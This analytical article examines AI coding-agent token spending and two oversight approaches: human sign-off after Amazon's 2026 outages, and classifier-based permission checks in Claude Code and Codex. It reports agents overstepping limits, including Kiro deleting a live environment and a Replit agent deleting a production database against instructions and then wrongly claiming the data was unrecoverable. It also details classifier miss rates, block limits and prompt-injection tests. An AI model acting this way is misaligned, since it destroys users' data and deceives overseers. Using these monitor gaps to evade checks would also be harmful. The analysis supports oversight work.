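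Jellyfish also divided developers into fifths by spending. The bottom fifth spent about $3 each over the quarter and merged 11 pull requests, or 28 cents per pull request. The top fifth spent $1,822 and merged 23, at a reported cost of $89 per pull request. Developers who use $3 of tokens in three months must be writing nearly all their code by hand, so the 28 cents isn't a meaningful price for a pull request.

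The top fifth merged 12 more pull requests than the bottom fifth and spent $1,819 more on tokens, or about $152 for each extra pull request. The two groups may have very different jobs, so this figure is the price of an extra pull request only if the top fifth would have merged as few as the bottom fifth without the extra tokens. If so, the tokens would be cheap, since an engineer who costs $300,000 a year and merges 23 pull requests a quarter costs about $3,300 per pull request.

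Jellyfish's report on the first half of 2026 estimates marginal returns for Cursor users at 324 companies. It concludes that the first million tokens yields about 11 pull requests and that later millions yield almost none. The return was negative between the third and fourth fifths of users. These can't be the effects of the tokens themselves. A single 40-turn agent run can use about 2 million tokens, so one million could hardly produce 11 pull requests unless the count leaves out cached input. A negative return is also hard to believe, since using more tokens doesn't reverse pull requests that have already been merged. The differences more probably arise because the groups contain different kinds of engineer.

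Jellyfish acknowledges in its August 2026 update that its comparisons between groups are correlational. Like the JetBrains results, they show output rising much more slowly than spending, and they cover far more companies. However, Jellyfish's advice that heavy spending pays once a pull request brings in about $69 of revenue relies on the same comparisons, so that figure isn't a sound basis for setting a budget.

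The JetBrains estimate is a better basis for a rough calculation because it compares engineers with themselves. If doubling an engineer's tokens causes 10% more output, and the output of a $300,000 engineer is worth $300,000, then doubling is worth $30,000 a year. That is almost ten times the added cost for an engineer at Anthropic's enterprise average of about $3,100 a year, but only half the added cost for one who already spends $60,000. If the true effect is 2%, at the bottom of the researchers' interval, doubling is worth $6,000, which still covers the added cost for an engineer at the average. The case for a bigger budget therefore depends heavily on how much the company already spends per engineer.

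### What a token count can measure

A token count measures how much an engineer uses agents, and multiplying it by the right prices gives the cost. A manager can also use about a month of counts to predict who will need the most budget. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five-week totals rank engineers quite reliably (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect), although an engineer's rank in a single week is a poor predictor of their rank the next week.

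Token use can't measure productivity, and neither can tokens per commit. A week with twice the usual commits uses only about 1.2 times the tokens, so tokens per commit fall by about 40% and the engineer looks much more efficient just because the week was productive. The ratio also changes with the model. At JetBrains, a week spent entirely on a newly released model used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits.

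A token cap is also a poor way to remove waste, because it would cut a lot of spending that was connected to output. It would mostly affect the heaviest third of JetBrains users, who accounted for 79% of all tokens. Only about 36% of their spending was unconnected to the week's commits, compared with 52% for the lightest third. Agarwal and colleagues suggest lowering the cost of each call first, and recording which task each agent session served. With that record, a company could see whether an expensive session led to a feature, a design decision or nothing.

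### An experiment with budgets

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of budgets directly by assigning them at random to agents working alone. The agents used small open models to repair 136 short programs, attempting each repair four times under each condition. Without a tight cap, they solved 73.5% of the tasks and used about 10,100 tokens per run. With a tight cap, they solved 53.5% and used 630 tokens per run.

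The cap reduced the average number of tokens per solved task roughly twelvefold, but it looks like a mistake when judged by marginal cost. Each additional task that the agents solved without the cap took about 47,000 extra tokens. At $5 per million, those tokens would cost 24 cents, which almost any company would pay for a working repair.

When Nabi and colleagues told the agent about its cap, its success rate was 4.4 points higher than when they imposed the same cap silently. But adding an unrelated sentence of similar length raised the rate by 7.2 points. Without that second test, they might have concluded that telling an agent its budget helps.

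These results come from tiny tasks and can't show what engineers would do with more money, but a company could copy the design. It would randomly give some teams a higher monthly allowance and keep the others' allowance the same. Randomizing whole teams is better than randomizing individuals because teammates share code and reviewers. Both groups should have the same models and get similar messages about the trial, since people may respond to the attention. The company would then compare all the teams as assigned, including engineers who never used their extra allowance. It should count changes that stay in use and the hours reviewers spend, as well as pull requests.

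Heilman and colleagues considered a randomised trial of Copilot infeasible because it would mean taking an established tool away from some engineers. They add that testing an improvement would show only its marginal benefit. But a company setting a budget needs to know the marginal benefit, and it can measure that without taking a tool away from anyone.

The main obstacle to measuring the effect of a bigger budget is the number of engineers needed. At JetBrains, an engineer's weekly commits typically differed from their own average by a factor of about two, which makes small effects hard to detect. The table estimates how many engineers a company would need to detect the gain at which a bigger budget pays for itself. It assumes that each engineer costs $300,000 a year, that the company has twelve weeks of data from before the change and twelve from after, and that the chance of detecting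 a real effect is 80%.

| Extra tokens per engineer per month | Gain needed to break even | Engineers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 2% | about 3,200 |
| $1,250 | 5% | about 530 |
| $2,500 | 10% | about 140 |

These numbers are minimums, because assigning whole teams rather than individuals would add noise, as would changes in people's work over time. Few companies could test whether an extra $500 a month breaks even, so most will have to use judgement. A company considering another $2,500 a month per engineer could get a useful answer by running a test with several hundred people for a few months.

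## The case for human sign-off after incidents

A single bad change can cost a company more than its agents do. An outage at Amazon's online shop on 5 March 2026 led to 6.3 million lost orders, according to NDTV's account of a Business Insider report on internal documents. If Amazon would have earned $1 from each order, the loss equals a year's token bill for about 2,000 developers at Anthropic's enterprise average. Supporters of human sign-off think that after an incident like this, a named person should have to approve each risky change before it takes effect.

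The case for human sign-off starts with how fast agents work. A company's tests, release tools and reviewing habits developed over years when people wrote the code, and they can't all adapt in the months it takes agents to double or triple the number of changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer ended up with about twice as many pull requests. A sign-off rule slows the most dangerous changes enough for someone to check them.

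The damage an agent can do is also much worse than the delay caused by review. Holding up a good change for a day sets the company back only that day, but the company may be unable to recover customers' records once a command deletes them. An agent can run such a command in seconds, so a reviewer can prevent the damage only by checking the command before it runs.

Sign-off also makes a specific person responsible for a change. An agent can't lose its job or its reputation, but an engineer who has to sign for a change has a reason to read it, and colleagues know whom to call when it fails at night. Without a signature, the developer can blame the agent, the reviewer can blame the tests, and nobody has to fix the process.

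An incident reveals a gap in the safeguards, so it is a sensible time to introduce human sign-off. Engineers may need weeks to find and close the gap, but a manager can require a second person's approval the same afternoon. Sign-off is then a stopgap, and its supporters needn't oppose agents. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, quotes the cybersecurity consultant Lukasz Olejnik, who calls this "an argument against speed for its own sake" and expects everybody to deploy AI.

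Human sign-off is worth little when the reviewer approves by reflex, so the case for requiring it depends on how often reviewers catch dangerous changes.

### Amazon's outages of March 2026

Amazon is the best-known company said to have introduced such a rule, but it denies having done so. The dispute began when the Financial Times reported on a 10 March meeting of Amazon's retail technology staff. The newspaper reported that four severe incidents had hit the retail website in one week. One was a six-hour outage on 5 March that kept shoppers from checking out.

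A briefing for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning the damage spread widely. It named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of several factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes another line, which said safeguards for new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established". The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

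Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the newspaper saw two versions of one document, and that the later one left out the reference to AI. Someone may have removed the reference because it was embarrassing, or because it was wrong.

Amazon replied on 11 March, publicly correcting the newspaper for the second time in three weeks, as Quinn notes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026). Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

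The briefing and Amazon's denial could both be right, because they partly concern different periods. The briefing described a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025, whereas the denial covers the outages discussed at one meeting, which all happened within about a week.

But a trend in incidents involving AI is hard to interpret without knowing how many changes involved AI. More than half of merged code is now AI-written, according to DX's *AI in engineering*. At that share, roughly half of all faulty changes would involve AI even if its code were as safe as people's.

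Amazon did tighten its rules for a while, if the documents that Business Insider obtained are accurate. They describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers and include ordering and payments, as The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* explains. Engineers working on these systems had to do three things before a change went live:

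- get two people to review it
- record it in an internal tool for documentation and approval
- use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, said the measures were temporary and would add "controlled friction" while Amazon built more durable safeguards, some using fixed rules and some using agents.

This is consistent with Amazon's denial, because the reset applied to important systems, not specifically to AI-assisted changes. The two-reviewer step may not have been new, since some teams had reportedly skipped or relaxed it, according to The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems*.

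Tying the rule to the system also makes it easier to enforce. A company can list its most important systems, but it can't always tell which changes an agent helped with. A junior engineer can avoid waiting for a senior colleague by not mentioning the agent. If most code is AI-written, the rule the Financial Times reported would also cover most changes, including trivial ones.

The internal documents give figures for two of the outages:

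| Date | Reported effect | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Wrong delivery times at checkout, 1.6 million errors, 120,000 lost orders | Partly Amazon's AI assistant, Q |
| 5 March | 99% drop in North American orders, 6.3 million lost orders | A change released without the formal documentation and approval process |

The outage linked to AI may be the one involving the outdated wiki, though Amazon didn't give a date for that incident. The other outage, reportedly caused by somebody bypassing the approval process, lost more than 50 times as many orders. A second reviewer doesn't help if engineers can still release a change without asking anyone. Making the approval tool compulsory addresses that problem more directly.

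The extra reviews needn't have been expensive. Suppose each of the 335 systems had 20 changes a week and each second review cost $15, the price used in the earlier examples. The reviews would then cost about $1.3 million over 90 days, not counting delays. Preventing one outage like that of 5 March would probably be worth far more, but the second reviewer would have had to spot the fault.

### After the 90 days

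The 90 days would have ended in early June. Amazon doesn't appear to have published results or said whether the two-reviewer rule lapsed or became permanent.

On 30 June, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reported that Amazon's top security engineer considered the practice of relying on human reviewers broken. "Humans are not terribly consistent," the engineer said.

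In October, Terkowitz (2026) published *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo urging Amazon's engineers to bring AI into their daily work as soon as possible. Terkowitz calls token use and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures and prefers long-term outcomes, but concedes that outcomes take time to appear and are hard to separate from everything else going on.

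The same difficulty applies to the reset. If outages became rarer over the summer, the second reviewer may have helped, but Amazon's engineers were presumably also repairing the faults behind the March incidents. Outages were also likely to become rarer anyway. A company that averages one severe incident a week will, by chance alone, have four or more in a single week about once a year, and the following week will usually have far fewer whatever the company does.

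### When an agent deletes a live system

Merge review offers no protection when an agent acts directly on a live system.

In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was down for 13 hours, four people told the Financial Times. As GeekWire recounts, they said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this and another outage were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

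Amazon attributes the disruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) that allowed more than it should have. Amazon says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that the second outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the outage had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

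Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. A misconfigured role would let any tool or engineer using it delete an environment, but one of them would still have to choose to do so. Nobody has published how often engineers with the same access make that choice, so we can't tell whether Kiro was more likely to make it than they are. There is less to dispute about the remedy, because Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

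Amazon's human sign-off rule for Kiro didn't work when it was needed. Kiro normally required two people's approval to push changes, but it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, and a human error had made those permissions too broad, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, including records of more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

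Lemkin had given an instruction, but the software didn't enforce it. Requiring him to approve the agent's actions might have worked if he had recognised the command as dangerous. Blocking the agent's access to the live database would have worked even if nobody had recognised the danger.

The outage of 5 March, the Kiro disruption and the Replit deletion all happened because an engineer or an agent could act without approval. No reviewer is known to have read the change or command and missed the problem. These cases therefore support software-enforced sign-off and narrower permissions much more strongly than they support having more people read more code.

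### Do AI-assisted changes fail more often?

A sign-off rule that covers only agents' changes makes most sense if those changes are riskier than people's. If agents produce more changes of the same quality as people's, a company may still need stricter checks, but it has little reason to exempt code that people wrote.

The standard measure is the change failure rate, the share of deployments (releases of code into live use) that fail. In 2024 DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, added a second measure called the rework rate. RedMonk (2025) defines it as the share of deployments that are unplanned and caused by production problems.

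Suppose a team deploys 200 times in a month. If 10 deployments fail and 16 are unplanned repairs, its change failure rate is 5% and its rework rate is 8%. Neither rate distinguishes code written by agents from code written by people, so a company has to label its changes before it can compare the two. Both rates also fall if the team adds many small, safe deployments.

DORA's latest report, published in May 2026, covers the return on investment from AI, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). In the report's model, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). That figure is modelled, not measured at real companies, but it shows how failures can multiply when a team deploys more often and a larger share of its deployments fail. A team that went from 100 deployments a month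 to 200 while its failure rate rose from 5% to 6% would go from five failures a month to 12.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* also reports that incidents per pull request are up 242% and monthly incidents are up nearly 60%. Both figures can be true of the same company only if its pull requests fell by more than half, but pull requests usually rise when a company adopts AI. The figures may come from different groups of companies or from different ways of averaging. The 242% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much riskier an AI-assisted change is.

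The survey behind DORA's 2025 report found that AI adoption raises both the amount of software delivered and the instability of delivery, according to Sev (2026) in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*. TechTarget reports that the survey had 5,000 respondents and that the researchers measured how outcomes changed as respondents used more AI, so the comparison is with people who use less AI. Respondents were judging their own work and teams, and heavy users may differ from light users in other ways, such as being under more pressure to ship quickly.

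CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, looked at the code itself. It scanned 470 public GitHub repositories and compared pull requests that showed signs of AI authorship with those that seemed to be human work. The results appear in Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a post that CodeRabbit sponsored:

| Type of problem | AI pull requests compared with human ones |
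|---|---|
| All bugs | 1.7 times as many |
| Critical and major issues | 1.3 to 1.7 times as many |
| Logic and correctness errors | 1.75 times as many |
| Security issues | 1.5 to 2 times as many |
| Readability issues | 3 times as many |

People made more typos and wrote more code that was difficult to test.

CodeRabbit counted defects in proposed code, not incidents. It found 194 logic and correctness errors per hundred AI pull requests, which implies about 111 per hundred human ones. Most of these errors must be minor or get fixed in time, because hardly any deployment would succeed if they usually caused failures in use. The comparison is also imperfect, because some of the "human" code probably had AI help that left no trace, and developers may give agents different kinds of work from what they do themselves. The data predate this year's models.

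Another vendor, Qodo, asked 500 American engineers and engineering leaders directly about incidents for its survey *The AI Coding Paradox*. 89% of organisations reported at least one AI-related production incident. Among enterprises with more than 10,000 employees, 40% reported an outage caused by AI-generated code, the highest share of any size group.

These numbers depend heavily on volume. If one change in a thousand causes an incident, a company that makes 1,000 changes has a 63% chance of at least one incident, and a company that makes 10,000 is almost certain to have one. Large enterprises would therefore report more outages than smaller companies even if their code were just as safe. Qodo's headline figures also have no comparison group, and nearly every organisation that has written software by hand for long enough has had an incident caused by that code.

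More recent data from build systems are somewhat reassuring. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) presents results from CircleCI, a service that automatically builds and tests code. In more than 22 million runs from August 2026, the success rate on main branches, which hold teams' shared code, had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were repairing broken main branches sooner. The improvement since earlier in the year suggests that teams are adapting, although a failed build isn't an incident, since it usually stops a fault before release.

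The share of changes that were reversed stayed steady at the company He and colleagues studied, which supports the same conclusion. The evidence that the number of changes has grown is therefore much stronger than the evidence that each change has become riskier. That favours stricter checks on every change that touches a critical system over a special rule for AI-assisted code. Amazon reportedly took the first approach in its reset.

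### Error budgets

Amazon's managers had to choose their rules after a bad week. Reliability engineers at Google popularised a way of settling such decisions in advance, called the error budget. A team first agrees how much of the time its service must work, and the budget is the amount of failure that this target permits:

allowed downtime = (1 − target) × length of the period

Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of failure. While the team is within this budget, it can release changes as fast as it likes. Once it has used up the budget, it stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target. Under Google's published example policy, the team must also write an analysis of what went wrong if a single incident uses more than a fifth of a four-week budget, which is about eight minutes at 99.9%.

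The table applies three illustrative targets to the outages at Amazon.

| Availability target | Allowed downtime in 30 days | Allowance used by a 6-hour outage | Allowance used by a 13-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 0.8 months | 1.8 months |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 8.3 months | 18 months |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 83 months | 181 months |

With a 99.9% target, the outage of 5 March used more than eight months' allowance. But if the team counts only the most recent 30 days, as many do, the outage drops out of the calculation after 30 days, so the team wouldn't have to stop releases for eight months. To use the error budget as a review threshold, a company would change only what happens when the budget runs out. Instead of stopping releases, it would require a second reviewer for every change to the service until the service was back within its target.

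With a rule like this, Amazon could have avoided part of the argument about AI. An error budget counts lost minutes regardless of cause, so extra review would have begun on 5 March whether or not an agent had been involved. The reset was due to last 90 days however the systems performed, whereas review under an error budget would end after about 30 days without further trouble and continue if the outages did. Because engineers and managers agree on the rule while things are calm, nobody has to decide under pressure how strict to be or whether the latest outage was bad enough to count.

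A budget fixed in advance can still be badly designed, because the result depends on what the company measures. The Kiro disruption lasted 13 hours. For Cost Explorer in the affected region, that equals 18 months of the downtime allowed under a 99.9% target. Averaged equally over all 39 regions, it is 20 minutes, which is less than half of one month's allowance and would not trigger extra review. The budget also doesn't show whether reviewers would catch the next fault.

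No company appears to have published an error budget for its coding agents. A company could give agent-made changes their own share of the allowance, say 20 of the 43.2 minutes, and require human sign-off on agents' work once they had used it. But someone would then have to decide which failures the agents caused, the same question over which Amazon and the Financial Times disagree. In the wiki incident, an AI tool gave the advice and an engineer acted on it. In the Kiro case, the agent reportedly deleted the environment, but Amazon blames the person who set the agent's permissions. A team that wanted to avoid reviews of its agents' work could classify both incidents as human error.

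Downtime is also a poor measure of irreversible harm. An agent that sends one customer's records to another causes no downtime, and an agent that deletes a database may use only an hour of the budget before the service is running again without its data. For actions like these, requiring approval only after a threshold is crossed means accepting the first loss. A company that can't accept that loss has to require approval from the start or give its agents no access.

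## The case for automated checks that call a person only when needed

People who have to approve hundreds of commands a day soon stop reading them. Supporters of automated checks therefore want a second model to check each action, block the ones that look dangerous, and bring in a person only after it has blocked several. They want the same protection as supporters of human sign-off, but doubt that a tired person's approval provides it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built such checkers into their coding agents, and Anthropic's is now the default in Claude Code.

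### Approval fatigue

Claude Code used to ask the user before most commands and file changes. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the acceptance rate at 97%.

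A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive person approves 99% of all commands. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Auto-review, Codex's automated checker, approves around 99% of the requests it handles, even though software can't get tired. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of permission requests. That suggests people pay more attention to plans, although a user may reject a plan because they prefer another design.

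The settings people choose are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python".

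*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Merge review may weaken in the same way. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied reviewers of agents' pull requests and found that, among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve.

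*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that asking a person about more actions can make an agent less safe. Testers in Anthropic's August study, described below, caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose a filter sends a person only a tenth of all actions, and that tenth contains 90% of the dangerous ones. If the person keeps catching 17% of the dangerous actions they see, they catch about 15% of all dangerous actions. A person who is asked about every action catches about 5% after the fiftieth prompt. In this example, asking less often triples the share caught, but 15% is still very poor, so the software's own blocks have to provide most of the protection.

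### How auto mode works

Claude Code's checker is called auto mode. As Anthropic described it in March, it sorts each action into one of three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do commands that the user has approved in advance, except that auto mode suspends any advance approval broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the team can inspect and undo them with its version-control system.
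3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that either allows the action or blocks it. This tier includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Anthropic's current documentation makes an exception to the second tier for certain sensitive files, including the settings of Claude Code itself.

The classifier works in two stages. The first stage outputs only a yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run. If an action is flagged, the second stage reasons step by step before deciding. Its input differs from the first stage's only in the final instruction, so nearly all of it is cached and costs little.

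Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, in case a plausible excuse sways the decision, and the results of tool calls, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or file (prompt injection). The classifier therefore lacks some useful facts. For example, if an agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

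The classifier has more than 20 default rules for what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier can still allow many of these actions if the user clearly asked for them. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user might have meant only the copies on their own machine, so auto mode should block the deletion.

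When the classifier blocks something, it sends the reason back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way. A false alarm therefore usually causes one retry and doesn't interrupt anyone.

Auto mode also blocks actions that the user has forbidden in conversation. This might have helped Jason Lemkin, whose Replit agent deleted a live database after he had told it to make no more changes. But the classifier rereads the conversation to find such instructions, so it can miss one that was lost when the harness compacted a long session. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule that denies the action.

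OpenAI's version relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can edit certain folders but can't reach the network. Auto-review checks only actions that would go outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users had to answer three prompts instead of 720.

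### The March results

Anthropic tested the first version of the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real "overeager" actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company. In an overeager action, an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
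|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through about ten more of every 100 overeager actions. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, the second stage avoids about 810 false alarms for each extra overeager action it allows. That is worthwhile if the action deletes a few files, but far too risky if it deletes the customer database.

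The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% false alarm rate because it is based on only about nine misses among 52 actions. Its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%, compared with about 0.3% to 0.5% for false alarms.

The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The test therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

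In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully read every command.

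### What the block limit can and can't do

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is one of the few published review thresholds in use. It counts blocked actions, which include both false alarms and near misses.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance that the classifier blocks a given harmless action and also the next two is

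0.004 × 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.000000064

or about 6 in 100 million. In a session with 100 checked actions, such a run could begin at any of 98 places, so the chance of at least one is about 6 in a million. On these numbers, three blocks in a row would almost always mean that the agent was attempting something dangerous.

The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which is doubtful. After a block, an agent often tries another way to reach the same goal, and the classifier may block that for the same reason. The classifier can also be missing a fact that matters to many actions. For example, it may block every upload to a storage service if it lacks the information that the service belongs to the company. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier is missing this kind of information.

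Suppose each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The chance of three in a row starting at a given action is then 0.004 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 1,000. About 5% of sessions with 100 checked actions would reach the limit through false alarms alone. Calling a person still makes sense in these sessions, because a person can supply the missing information. But a company shouldn't treat every call as evidence of a dangerous agent.

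An agent is more likely to reach the limit of 20 in a long session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 false alarms take 5,000 checked actions on average. Few sessions are that long, but an agent that runs for days could get there. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex's checker, Codex interrupts the agent's work on a request after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The ten-in-50 limit is a rate, so an agent won't reach it just by working for a long time.

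Neither company's limit counts dangerous actions that the checker misses. If the classifier catches 83% of overeager actions and the agent attempts three, the chance that the classifier catches all three is 0.83³, or 57%. In the other 43% of cases, at least one runs, and the user may never hear about it. Such a limit therefore can't make up for a high miss rate. It mainly stops an agent from repeatedly attempting something that the classifier won't allow.

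The return to manual approval may also be brief. Claude Code shows the user the action, and auto mode resumes if they approve it. A company can't set a stricter limit, because both numbers are fixed.

In most unattended runs, reaching the limit no longer brings in a person. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached the limit. According to the current documentation, it now blocks the action and lets the agent continue. This is convenient for overnight work, but an agent could be blocked dozens of times before an engineer arrives in the morning. A company that wants someone to look sooner has to set up its own alert.

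### Testers against the classifier

In the study Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding task. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode.

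The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
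| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People as inattentive as these testers would add almost nothing to the classifier. Requiring both a tester and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also did worse in long sessions, falling from about 17% to about 5%, as mentioned earlier, while the classifier's results stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. If so, the figures exaggerate how much any one person's attention declined.

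Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no stake in the code and nothing to lose if an agent wiped the test database. A developer would presumably look harder at a command aimed at their own company's live systems. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The testers' 13.6% may well be too low for real work, but developers would have to be more than six times as good as these testers to match the classifier.

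However, the study measured only how many dangerous commands each side caught, so a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate came from an earlier version of the classifier, and Anthropic gave no new figure in August.

The block rate at one Anthropic customer, the software company Gusto, is weak evidence that the classifier stops dangerous actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto could therefore see about the same figure even if its agents never attempted anything dangerous. Gusto's engineers also say the blocks made sense to them, which is better evidence than the percentage.

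In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But Willison notes that it still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation, especially of its resistance to prompt injection. Willison would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

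Anthropic hired outsiders to attack auto mode. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This second result is weak evidence for auto mode because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. With all permission checks off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about once in 1,100 attempts.

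### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, starting with those that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A grade of 7 meant serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database.

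Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level it tested.

These are real users working on their own code, so one objection to the study of testers doesn't apply here. But users chose which mode to work in, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck about leaving auto mode to check each action by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, switches to manual approval when an agent is reviewing colleagues' pull requests. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if both modes are equally safe.

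The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose they flag 1,000 per million manual sessions and 3,000 per million auto mode sessions. The flagged sessions would then include 63 serious cases per million manual sessions and 72 per million in auto mode, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether anything like this happened. The result is therefore weaker evidence for auto mode than the study of testers, even though it comes from real work.

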